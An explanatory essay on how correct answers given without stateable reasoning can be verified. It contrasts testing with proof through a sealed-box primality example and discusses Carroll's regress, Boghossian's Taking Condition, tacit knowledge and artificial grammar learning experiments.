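# Verifying correct answers whose reasoning cannot be stated: testing versus proof

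## What does it mean to have a correct answer whose reasoning cannot be stated?

People and computer systems often give correct answers without being able to say how they reached them. The subject belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to logic and computer science, which study how to show that an answer or a program is correct. It has become more important in practice because language models, the systems behind chatbots, now answer questions in mathematics and medicine by steps that nobody can follow.

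The running example is an imaginary sealed box that takes a question and prints an answer without showing any working. It prints three answers. The first is that a certain 300-digit number is divisible by p, a smaller number greater than 1 that the box also prints. The second is that a different 300-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. The third is that a certain patient, whose records the box's owner has entered, will relapse within a year.

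Anyone can check the claim about p with one division. If there is no remainder, the claim is true, whether the box found p by a clever method or by luck. Finding p may be much harder than checking it. In September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Cognition used about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time to split a 260-digit number into its two prime factors, and a single multiplication confirms the result. The 300-digit number from the same factoring contest is still unsolved, but if a box printed one of its factors, mathematicians could verify it immediately.

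The digits of a prime number do not show that it is prime. Checking a 300-digit number by trying divisors would mean going up to its square root, which has 150 digits. Some faster methods use a certificate, which is extra information that lets anyone check a particular answer quickly, but the statement "this number is prime" does not include one.

We cannot check the claim about the patient by calculation. We have to wait a year to see what happens, but the doctor has to choose a treatment now, and the treatment may change the outcome. Even then, we will learn little about the box from the outcome, because a coin toss would have produced the same forecast half the time.

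### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each round involves a vast number of simple arithmetic operations on the text and a fixed set of numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. During training, an automatic procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps, first so that the model predicts existing text better and later so that it produces answers that people or automatic graders score highly. No programmer writes a rule for the model to tell primes from other numbers.

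Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. These steps look like the working that is missing when a model gives only an answer. But the same weights produce both the chain of thought and the answer, and experiments are needed to determine whether the text includes what led to the answer.

### Four senses of "cannot be stated"

In the simplest case, the reasoner withholds its reasons. For example, a company may sell forecasts of relapse and keep its formula secret. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, uses Jenna Burrell's term for this, "intentional concealment", and distinguishes it from "technical illiteracy", where the user lacks the training to understand how a model works. Disclosure would end the concealment, and a competent adviser could explain the model to the user, but neither problem tells us much about what reasoning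 is.

A reasoner may also be unable to report reasons that an onlooker could work out. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible courses of play, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. A child with some practice may never lose and still be able to say only that the moves looked right. Someone who watched enough games could write down the three rules that the child's play follows.

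The reasoning behind an answer may be written out in full but be too long for a person to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had developed with Claude, the company's language model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The proof leaves out no steps, but at one line a second, eight hours a day, a reader would need about 590 days to get through it. The Lean community certified it within a day, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human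 yet fully understands it.

Finally, there may be no description much shorter than the mechanism itself. Lillicrap and Kording's example is the board game Go. Players have long tried to distil it into instructional books, largely without success, because any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalises this idea by treating a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. If K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, and it would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which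 is a contradiction.

Counting shows that most functions cannot be written down much more briefly than as a complete table. Suppose a yes-or-no forecast of relapse depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about the patient. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of facts, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible ways to assign a forecast to each combination. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of at most a million bits. So fewer than one in 2^48,575 of the possible ways of forecasting can be written down even 5 per cent more briefly than as a complete table.

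This does not show that any actual model lacks a shorter description. Training does not pick a function at random, and the training data comes from a world with regularities. Rao's theorem also requires an explanation to agree with the model on every input, and he shows that an explanation covering only one region of inputs can be much simpler than the whole model. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, so no general procedure can decide whether a network has no short description or whether people have failed to find one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between systems that are opaque in principle and systems that people could understand if they did not have so many connections. It may be impossible to say which kind a given language model is.

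### What the weights state

Anyone who has a model's weights has, in a trivial sense, a statement of its procedure, because the weights and the elementary operations determine every answer. Lillicrap and Kording agree that this description is complete, but say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to this description.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that a network's list of weights is not its algorithm, and that asking for something else is not just a matter of taste, because an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that carry it out. This is partly a choice about how to define a word. Lillicrap and Kording offer a more practical standard. They say a useful description of a network would let programmers write an equally good network directly, without training it. The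 three rules of noughts and crosses meet that standard, but a printout of weights doesn't, because it can only be used to run the same network again.

Another difficulty, besides length, is what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses this problem, in which the quantities that a network constructs for itself may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. Suppose someone discovered that the box predicts relapse whenever its internal quantity number 4,117 exceeds 0.3. That statement is short and exact, but a doctor could not use it until somebody found out what the quantity measures. Knowing how the network was trained does not remove the difficulty either. Engineers understand the few screens of code that define the training procedure well, but *How Complexity Contributes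 to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even full access to the learning mechanism leaves the learning process opaque.

The question, then, is about statements that a person can grasp. From here on, an opaque system is one whose steps from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access to it. Philosophers disagree about the source of opacity. Claus Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, which makes opacity a relation between a method and its users. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, replies to such accounts that some opacity does not arise from users' limitations. If he is right, training users better will not always help.

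### True, valid, reliable, justified

"Correct" can describe a conclusion, a step of reasoning, a reasoner or a person's belief, and one of these can be correct when another is not. Suppose that, unknown to its owner, the box tests every number n above 2 by raising 2 to the power n − 1, dividing the result by n, and printing "prime" if the remainder is 1. For n = 13, it computes 2^12 = 4,096, which is 315 × 13 + 1. The remainder is 1, so the box prints "prime", and this conclusion is true.

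The inference is not valid. A valid inference cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but this one does at n = 341. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2^10 by 341 leaves remainder 1, and so does dividing 2^340, which is a product of thirty-four copies of 2^10. The box therefore prints "prime", although 341 = 11 × 31. A remainder other than 1 does validly show that a number above 2 is not prime, because a theorem of Fermat guarantees remainder 1 for every prime above 2.

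Still, the box's answer of "prime" is a reliable inference, in the sense that it has good but uncertain support. There are about 1.09 billion primes up to 25 billion, and only 21,853 other numbers in that range pass the calculation, so roughly one in 50,000 of the numbers the box calls prime is not. This rate assumes that every number in the range is equally likely to be entered. A malicious user who entered only numbers like 341 would get a wrong answer every time.

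Suppose the box has two owners. One has checked thousands of its answers against a published table of primes. The other bought it yesterday and trusts it because of its handsome casing. When the box correctly declares a twelve-digit number prime, both believe it. They make the same inference from the same box, but only the first has any evidence that the box is reliable. Philosophers dispute how much this difference matters. Some hold that a justified believer must have reasons available. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer has such reasons.

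### Testing, proof and the single answer

Testing means comparing a system's answers on sample questions with answers known to be right. A tester who tried the box on every whole number from 3 to 340 would record 338 correct answers, but the box would get 341 wrong. Ernst, in the university lecture slides *Code verification*, asks how testing, which runs the program, can determine facts about all its possible runs. When there are few possible questions, a tester can try them all, so the 338 tests do show that the box is right for every number from 3 to 340, but nobody can try every 300-digit number.

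A proof reaches a claim through a series of steps, each allowed by an accepted rule, and it can cover infinitely many cases at once. The Riemann Hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeros of a certain function, which are the inputs where its value is zero. *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) explains that a proof has to account for all the relevant zeros, not just a collection of examples. But a proof establishes only the claim it ends with. Even if we proved that the box always computes its remainders correctly, it would still wrongly report 341 as prime.

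Testing and proof can each be applied to a whole system or to one of its answers. For ordinary software, an abstract in the grant database Grantome contrasts formal verification, which establishes that a program is correct on all inputs before anyone runs it, with a checker, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for a particular input. Research on AI has the same division. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) defines a model's correctness as the extent to which it computes a desired function, and mentions separate work on "self-proving" models, which demonstrate the correctness of their outputs to a fixed verifier.

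A poor system can give answers that are easy to trust. If the box named a wrong divisor ninety-nine times in a hundred, its owner could check each answer by division and keep only the correct ones. A box that correctly forecast relapse for ninety-five patients in a hundred would be an excellent system, but the doctor still would not know whether a particular patient was one of the other five. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a model that does no better than chance on a two-way classification. If the model also gives explanations that help the user see which answers are right, the user has grounds to trust it in particular cases, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged.

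### The two questions

By the definition above, an inference is valid if no step of that kind could lead from truth to falsehood. The definition does not seem to require anyone to state the rule behind the step, but applying it requires someone to say what kind of step it was. The box's step from "remainder 1" to "13 is prime" fits the rule "remainder 1 means prime", which fails at 341. It also fits the same rule restricted to numbers from 3 to 340, which never fails. Philosophical theories of inference differ over what could make one of these rules the reasoner's own.

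Can testing alone establish that a language model's unexplained answers are correct? This question hardly arises for the divisor p, because the owner of the box can do the division. It does arise for the prime number when the answer comes without a certificate, and it arises fully for the patient, because the doctor has only the box's past results to go on until the year is over.

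## Can an inference be valid if nobody can state its rule?

In 1895 the logician Charles Dodgson, under his pen name Lewis Carroll, published a short dialogue showing that people could not state what allows the step every time they draw a conclusion and add that to the premises, though it seems fair to ask them to. Philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, as a classic, but it drew no reply in Dodgson's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction of the same name.

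### Carroll's regress

Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* takes a small argument from Euclid. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but has not yet accepted a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z.

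Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant C. The Tortoise does so once Achilles has written it in his notebook with the other premises. But he points out that he could accept A, B and C and still doubt D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down D, and the Tortoise grants it and asks about E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and says there are several million to come.

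Suppose the notebook holds k premises. The statement that these k premises lead to Z is not one of them, so Achilles adds it, and the notebook now holds k + 1. He then needs the statement that these k + 1 premises lead to Z, which is also missing. However many statements he adds, the list never includes the rule for inferring Z from the whole list. The additions also give Z no further support, because A and B already guaranteed it.

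So if every rule had to become a premise before anyone could use it, nobody would ever finish an inference. At some point the reasoner has to move from the premises to the conclusion by a rule that is not among them. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, points out that giving the Tortoise a rule instead of a premise would not help. The Tortoise could agree to "from A and B, infer Z", just as he agreed to C, and still not infer Z. He lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion. Harman adds that all reasoning needs this readiness, so the story reveals nothing special about logic.

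The rule can still be put into words, as C does in one short sentence. The regress only prevents Achilles from making every rule a premise of the argument in which he uses it. He could still write the rule down separately and check that it never leads from truth to falsehood, although he would have to use some rule to check it. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch's broader conclusion from the dialogue that no set of explicit precepts can sum up a form of human activity. Carroll's argument shows that even someone with a complete list of precepts must also be able to apply them, but it does not support Winch's conclusion if that means some precepts must remain unwritten.

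Some rules never fail, yet nobody could ever state them. For example, a rule might allow the step from "n is greater than 5" to "n is greater than 3" only for numbers in some chosen set. Each choice of set gives a different rule, and none of them can fail. Georg Cantor's work implies that there are more sets of whole numbers than finite sentences, so most of these rules cannot be stated. But no machine could follow an unstatable rule, because the machine's program would be a statement of it. The sealed box has a finite program, so its rule can be stated in the same trivial sense that a network's weights are a statement of its procedure. People may still lack a statement they can understand.

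### Knowing how, and following a rule

In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used Carroll's story to argue that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. A pupil may memorise and accept every rule in a logic textbook but still be unable to see what follows from two premises, while another may argue well without having heard of a rule. Ryle thought that knowing a rule of inference is an ability, which people show in the conclusions they draw and the mistakes they catch. He thought Aristotle could write down rules of good argument only because some people already argued well.

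This fits the child who never loses at noughts and crosses and cannot say why, but it does not tell us which rule the child's ability follows. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil is correct up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing that he is carrying on as before. His earlier answers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". His teacher can give him a second rule for interpreting the first, but he may misread that too, and the teacher, like Achilles, would then have to add another.

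Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that we see it in what people do when they follow or break the rule. Achilles warns the Tortoise that Logic will take him by the throat. *Logic's Rule (Staying In The Zone)* (2023) describes how Wittgenstein dispels this impression of logic as a despot. Doing what an order says is simply what we call following it, so no further force has to connect the order to the act.

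Saul Kripke turned the pupil's case into a more general problem. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) presents it as the question of what could make it true that someone follows modus ponens, the rule that takes us from p and "if p then q" to q. The person might instead follow a different rule that gives the same results in every case simple enough for them to work out, but different results beyond that. The sealed box raises the same question on a small scale, since it could be following either the general rule about remainders or the one restricted to numbers up to 340. We can open the box and read its program, but we cannot do this with a person.

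### What follows and what to believe

Even a valid rule that can be stated does not determine what people should believe. Modus ponens, Harman's example, has no exceptions, but the advice "if you believe p and believe that if p then q, believe q" has many.

Suppose the box's owner believes that every number above 2 that passes the box's test is prime, and she learns that 341 passes. These two beliefs imply that 341 is prime, but she then notices that 11 divides it. She should give up her belief about the test. Modus ponens establishes only that her two beliefs cannot both be true if 341 is not prime, and does not determine which one she should drop.

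Harman gives other reasons for distinguishing implication from reasoning. A mind has limited room, so filling it with trivial consequences would be irrational even if they were all true. Valid steps can also lead from probable premises to an improbable conclusion. If ten independent beliefs are each 90 per cent likely to be true, the statement that all ten are true follows from them, but it is only about 35 per cent likely. Harman suspected that logic must have some special role in reasoning, but reported that he had tried and failed to say what it was.

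### Inferences that are good because of their content

In the 1950s the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that many good inferences do not depend on logical form, and Robert Brandom later developed the idea. Brandom's example is "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, so Princeton is east of Pittsburgh." The conclusion must be true if the premise is, but the sentence contains no "if", "all" or "not" for a logical rule to work on. Philosophers call this a material inference because it depends on what "west" and "east" mean, and anyone who understands those words can make it.

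We can see the difference by replacing words. If we consistently change the subject matter of an instance of modus ponens, the result is still valid. But if we replace "west of" with "larger than" and "east of" with "older than", we get "Pittsburgh is larger than Princeton, so Princeton is older than Pittsburgh", which is a bad inference. Brandom defines a formally valid inference as one that is good and remains good under every such replacement. On his account, people can tell good inferences from bad ones before they have any logical vocabulary, and words such as "if" then let them say what they were already doing.

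The usual reply is that the speaker has left out a premise: for any places x and y, if x is west of y, then y is east of x. Adding it makes the inference about Pittsburgh formally valid. The reply is correct, but any inference can be made formally valid by adding a premise. "The remainder is 1, so the number is prime" becomes formally valid if we add "every number above 2 with remainder 1 is prime", but that premise is false, since 341 is a counterexample. The doctor can make the forecast of relapse formally valid by adding that every patient with such records relapses within a year, which nobody knows to be true.

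Carroll's regress also limits the reply. Someone who insists on the premise about west and east must still use modus ponens to reach the conclusion, and cannot turn that rule into a premise too. This leaves the question of why logical rules may go unstated when rules about compass directions may not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, offer a psychological answer. The step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" has the general pattern "X is Y, so X is Z", and a mind with that pattern built in would ascribe every property it could think of to everything. A person who really infers that apples are coloured must therefore also have the thought that red things are coloured, and a built-in logical rule then produces the conclusion from the two thoughts.

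In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris objects to models of this kind on the grounds that "everything red is coloured" is a fact about the world and does not tell anyone what to believe. Only a rule about beliefs could do that, and people reasoning about roses are thinking about roses, not about their beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that when the thought "everything red is coloured" is not involved, the step from "red" to "coloured" will be a mere association, which can weaken with repeated experience of one idea without the other. Experiments could test that prediction, but the outcome would not affect whether the step is valid, since nothing can be red without being coloured.

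These examples show that people can make valid inferences without stating the rule, and perhaps without ever having thought of it. The rule can still be stated in every case, since anyone who is asked can supply the sentence about west and east.

### Must the reasoner see that the conclusion follows?

A thermostat changes state without inferring anything, and a person whose mind wanders isn't inferring either. Boghossian proposes that a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. He calls this the Taking Condition. He imagines a depressive man in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, and does so because of its content, but the man has not inferred the second from the first.

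Boghossian uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone claims to infer it directly from the Peano axioms, the standard assumptions about whole numbers, without knowing Andrew Wiles's proof or any intermediate steps. The step would preserve truth. Boghossian holds that the person would still be unjustified, and that it is hard to see how this could be an inference at all, because no ordinary person could take the axioms to support the theorem directly. He makes an exception for people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, to whom many facts about numbers were obvious. Readers face much the same gap between axioms and theorem when a language model prints a true theorem without a proof.

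It is difficult to say what taking is. If taking is a belief that the conclusion is true if the premises are, it resembles Carroll's C, and we have to keep it from becoming another premise. If it means following a rule, we get another circle. To follow the rule "answer every email at once", I must understand the rule, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that I should answer it. That is already an inference, so we cannot explain all inference as rule-following of this sort. In 2012 Boghossian ended up treating rule-following as something that cannot be analyzed further.

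Boghossian is more hopeful in his later work. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) suggests that in basic cases the thinker has a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This impression can guide the thinker without a further inference, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left doesn't have to work out what to do each time.

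The Taking Condition is demanding, but it does not require reasoners to state their rules. Boghossian explicitly includes cases in which a thinker sees that the premises support the conclusion without knowing which principle makes the step good. He thinks the taking is tacit in quick everyday inferences, like a practised phone user's grasp of how to unlock the phone.

Boghossian excludes "machine inferences" because he uses "inference" to mean something we hold the reasoner responsible for, and we hold a machine's designers or users responsible instead. By this standard, the box does not infer that 13 is prime. Its owner does infer "the number is prime" from "the box printed 'prime'" and "the box is usually right". She can state her premises in full, though she knows nothing about how the box works. Boghossian acknowledges that he is choosing the sense of "inference" that interests him, so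 his exclusion of machines is not evidence that their answers are less accurate.

### Inferring without knowing why

Some philosophers reject the Taking Condition. Wright (2012), in his comments on Boghossian, recommends dropping it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, would replace it with a requirement that a theory of inference explain what is wrong with someone who infers q from p while judging that p is no reason to believe q.

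Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* gives the clearest example of an inference whose rule the thinker cannot state. While you wait at the post office, the clerk talks to the customer ahead of you, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her words, tone of voice, facial expressions and handling of the parcels, but you could not say so or name any general link between these things and kindness. Siegel counts this as an inference because your conclusion is only as good as what you are responding to. For example, if the clerk handles parcels carefully only out of habit, that is a poor reason to think she is kind.

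A defender of the Taking Condition could say that you do take something to support your conclusion, namely that something about the clerk shows kindness. Siegel replies that the clerk's particular expressions and gestures lead you to the conclusion, rather than this vague thought, and that they also explain why you have the thought.

Valaris, by contrast, argues that we judge other people's emotions from their faces by a process that is opaque to us, and that a mistake there is more like an optical illusion than like bad reasoning. That seems right for a misread frown. But if an applicant's accent leads a manager to think him dishonest, and the manager does not realise that the accent is the cause, we would criticise the manager for prejudice rather than excuse the judgement as an illusion. This supports Siegel's view of at least some judgements whose grounds the person cannot report.

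On Siegel's account, a person can infer an answer without being able to explain how they reached it. But her account covers only transitions that affect how rational the subject is, and she sets aside the early stages of vision, which psychologists also call "inference". An opaque system would qualify only if we could sensibly call it rational or irrational, and a philosopher who accepts everything Siegel says about the post office example could still deny that a machine can be either.

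### Built-in rules

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that a transition is an inference if it runs between representations that have parts, as sentences do, and happens because the arrangement of those parts fits a logical rule built into the system. This basic definition does not require the transition to be rational. For example, a mind with a suitable rule would move from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and would make the same move for any other adjective and noun. A rule is built in if the system would move in accordance with it whenever nothing interfered. The rule does not have to be written anywhere in the mind, which avoids Carroll's regress. They also describe a richer kind of inference, which the thinker is disposed to endorse.

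Under their definition, whether an opaque system infers depends on its internal organisation. Suppose the sealed box has a routine that prints "prime" whenever the remainder is 1. The routine follows a rule about remainders rather than a logical rule, so the step is not an inference. Suppose a second box stores the sentence "every number above 2 with remainder 1 is prime" and has modus ponens built in. It would be inferring, if the stored sentence is a representation of the right kind. The two boxes would give the same answers, including the same wrong answer for 341, so nobody could tell from the answers which one infers.

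This account also offers a partial reply to Kripke. If a blow to the head makes someone draw an absurd conclusion, the cause lies in the nervous system below the level of thought, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not count the result as part of the person's rule. Similarly, if a power surge made the box print "prime" for 10, that would be a malfunction. When it prints "prime" for 341, its program is running as it should, and the error is in the rule. We have to know something about the mechanism to tell these cases apart, and for an opaque system we may not know enough.

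### Intuitions about what follows

Following an argument feels different from merely agreeing with each line of it. Chudnoff illustrates this in *Inferential Seemings* with the formula for the number of ways to choose a group of r things from n. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three things from ten in order. Each group of three appears in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so there are 720 ÷ 6 = 120 groups. The general formula is n! / ((n − r)! r!), where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

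A student may accept the formula without seeing how it comes from this reasoning. Chudnoff suggests that such a student is taking out "an additional epistemic loan", perhaps by trusting the textbook's author. When the algebra becomes clear, the student's belief can rest on the premises alone. The formula may still not look obvious in itself, but the student now sees that it follows from them. People who use an opaque system can't remove this extra dependence by looking at the steps, so they have to rely on something else, such as the system's track record.

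Dogramaci (2012), in *Intuitions for inferences*, asks why we can draw some conclusions immediately and not others. If you know that all dolphins are mammals and that all mammals are born live, you can see at once that all dolphins are born live. What you know about π also determines whether most of its first ten digits are odd, but you probably have to work them out. (Seven of the ten are odd.)

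Both conclusions follow, so validity cannot explain the difference. Proof length cannot explain it either, because the step about dolphins takes nine or ten lines in a typical textbook system that allows only a few basic rules. People also differ in what they can see immediately. Dogramaci supposes that Ramanujan could have immediately seen things about π that others cannot, even if he started with the same knowledge. So an opaque system's answer may look like a leap only because of our own limits.

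Dogramaci looks for the explanation in our intuitions, and he asks only what a reasoner can claim from his or her own point of view. Features hidden from the box's owner therefore cannot support her claim, however well the box works. He allows that hidden features may matter when we assess someone else's reasoning.

### Validity and entitlement

An inference can be valid even if nobody can state its rule, because validity is a relation between premises and a conclusion and does not depend on what anyone can say. For example, if Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, it already followed from them when Fermat wrote it down in about 1637, more than 350 years before Wiles's proof.

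This result is weaker than it looks in mathematics, because a true theorem could not have been false, so a step that ends in one can never lead from truth to falsehood. "Snow is white, so 13 is prime" would pass that test. To exclude it, we have to consider the kind of step, as the definition of validity used here requires. But one step can belong to many kinds. The box's step to "13 is prime", for example, fits both the restricted rule about remainders and the general one.

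Logicians usually count an argument as valid if at least one of its patterns never fails, even if others do. If we treat the restricted rule as such a pattern, the step about 13 is valid, although the box's general method is not. But the validity of this step doesn't assure us that the box will be right about the next number someone enters. For that, we would need to know which rule the box follows.

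Whether an inference is valid is a separate question from whether anyone is entitled to believe its conclusion. In a 2003 exchange with Williamson, Boghossian sets out two minimum requirements for an inference to pass justification from premises to conclusion. The thinker must be justified in believing the premises, and that justification must not depend on already being justified in believing the conclusion. Something else must also connect the premises to the conclusion, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

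Valaris gives the example of Tom, who believes that spots on a person's face are the mark of a demon and that anyone with the mark will soon die. Tom sees spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of an advanced disease, so they do indicate that death is near. Valaris holds that Tom's belief is still unjustified, however reliable the sign, because Tom has no good reason to take the spots as evidence. A reliabilist would put more weight on how often such conclusions are true.

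*On the status and sources of the a priori* (2023) suggests that no single answer covers every inference. For some "blind" inferences, which people make without considering the rule, it is enough that the step is valid, while for others the thinker also needs justified beliefs about the step. One proposed explanation of the difference is that a blind inference passes on justification if following its rule is part of having some concept, provided the concept is not defective. For instance, a person who never inferred "p" from "p and q" would hardly understand "and".

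The proviso is necessary because people can invent bad concepts. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior introduced the word "tonk" with two rules: from p, infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q", infer q. Together they let us infer any statement from any other, so no one is justified in using them just because they define the word. The box's rule about remainders does not qualify as part of a concept, because a person can understand what a prime number is without having heard of the test. The box's owner therefore needs some other reason to believe what it prints.

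## Do people reason correctly by rules they cannot state?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills such as cycling. A cyclist may have no idea how she stays upright, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well. We can also recognize a friend at a glance, but any description we give of him would fit millions of other people. Polanyi thought that in both cases we rely on many details without attending to them, and that attending to them can ruin the performance, as when a pianist starts to think about his fingers.

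In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) states the cyclist's rule. A cyclist tipping to one side should steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of tilt. At twice the speed, the same tilt requires a curve with four times the radius. He adds that nobody can learn to balance by memorising this rule, any more than Ryle's pupil could learn to reason by memorising a textbook.

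So a physicist can state the rule that the cyclist cannot. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement might discover how we keep our balance, and said only that we can ride before anyone has found out. He made a stronger claim about recognition, that what students learn by identifying diseases, rocks and plants in practical classes cannot be put into words or even conveyed by pictures. Researchers can test this claim by trying to write the instructions and seeing whether they work.

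Polanyi's experimental evidence came from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when they saw those syllables, but could not correctly say which syllables preceded it. They had knowledge they could not report, but it was a link between a syllable and a shock, which is hardly reasoning by a rule.

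### Learning an artificial grammar

In 1967 the American psychologist Arthur Reber published an experiment meant to show that people can learn a system of rules without noticing. He used an artificial grammar, which is a diagram of points joined by one-way arrows, each marked with a letter. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down their letters produces a grammatical string. One grammar from his later studies uses the letters M, R, T, V and X and produces strings such as MTTVRX, VXVT and VXM.

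In a typical experiment of this kind, participants memorise grammatical strings without being told about any rules. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to judge whether new strings are grammatical. They usually get about 65 per cent right, when guessing would give 50. They cannot state the rules, and many say they were guessing. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar.

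Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, proposed that participants simply remembered which pairs of letters they had seen. To test this, they gave 59 students twenty whole strings to study for ten minutes, and another 30 only a list of letter pairs, each appearing about as often as in the strings. Nobody could work out the grammar's longer patterns from this list. All the students then judged the same new strings.

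The students who had seen whole strings did better overall, but some test strings began with a letter that the grammar does not allow there, and a list of pairs does not show which letters can come first. Without those strings, the students who had studied pairs got 61.0 per cent right and the others 59.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

In their next experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau had every student study whole strings, and they changed the test. Some ungrammatical strings contained a pair that never occurs in the grammar, such as the MX in MXVT. Others contained only permitted pairs, but one was in the wrong place. For example, VR and RX both occur in the grammatical string MTTVRX, but VRX is ungrammatical because no grammatical string begins with VR. Each student's score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings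 they wrongly rejected, so guessing would give a score of about zero. The average score was 19.6 for strings with a forbidden pair and 7.0 for strings with a misplaced one.

The score of 7.0 was still better than that of students who had studied random strings, so participants had learned something about position, mostly about how strings begin. But if they had learned the grammar, they should have rejected misplaced pairs as easily as forbidden ones. The sealed box had a similar fault. Its rule agrees with the definition of a prime number on nearly every number and differs only on numbers like 341. VRX likewise shows that the participants' rule differs from the grammar.

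Participants could also report much of what they had learned when asked an easier question. Perruchet and Pacteau showed 58 other students all 25 possible pairs and asked how sure they were of having seen each one. Permitted pairs averaged 4.4 on a six-point scale and the rest 3.3. The researchers then calculated how well each student would have done by rejecting every string that contained an unrecognised pair. For some students, they adjusted the cut-off for "unrecognised" to make the proportion of rejections realistic. The average score would have been 18.9, close to the 17.2 the earlier students achieved. This shows that knowledge of pairs would be enough to produce scores like these, but not that people use it consciously when they judge a string.

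Reber also had evidence from a study with Lewis, in which participants rearranged scrambled letters into grammatical strings. How often they produced each pair of letters correlated at 0.72 with how often it occurred in the whole grammar, but at only 0.04 with how often it occurred in the strings they had studied. They seemed to know something beyond the examples. Perruchet and Pacteau reply that the experimenters made the puzzles by scrambling the grammatical strings that participants had not studied. The puzzles therefore contained many of the letters that were scarce in the studied strings, which pushed participants towards the pairs typical of the whole grammar.

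In other experiments, participants did better than chance even when the test used a different set of letters, which seems to require knowledge of an abstract pattern. But a computer simulation that stores only pairs and triples of letters from the training strings can do better than people on such tests. In *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, a reply to Reber and another critic, Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) likewise argue that pairs and triples account for performance on the standard tests.

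In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) usefully separated two questions that Reber's conclusion had combined: whether people learn without being aware of what they learn, and whether they learn abstract rules or only examples and fragments. On the first question, they concluded that people are almost always aware of what they learn. In *Implicit learning from a computer-science perspective*, Kugel (2011) found this implausible from the viewpoint of someone who tries to build systems that learn.

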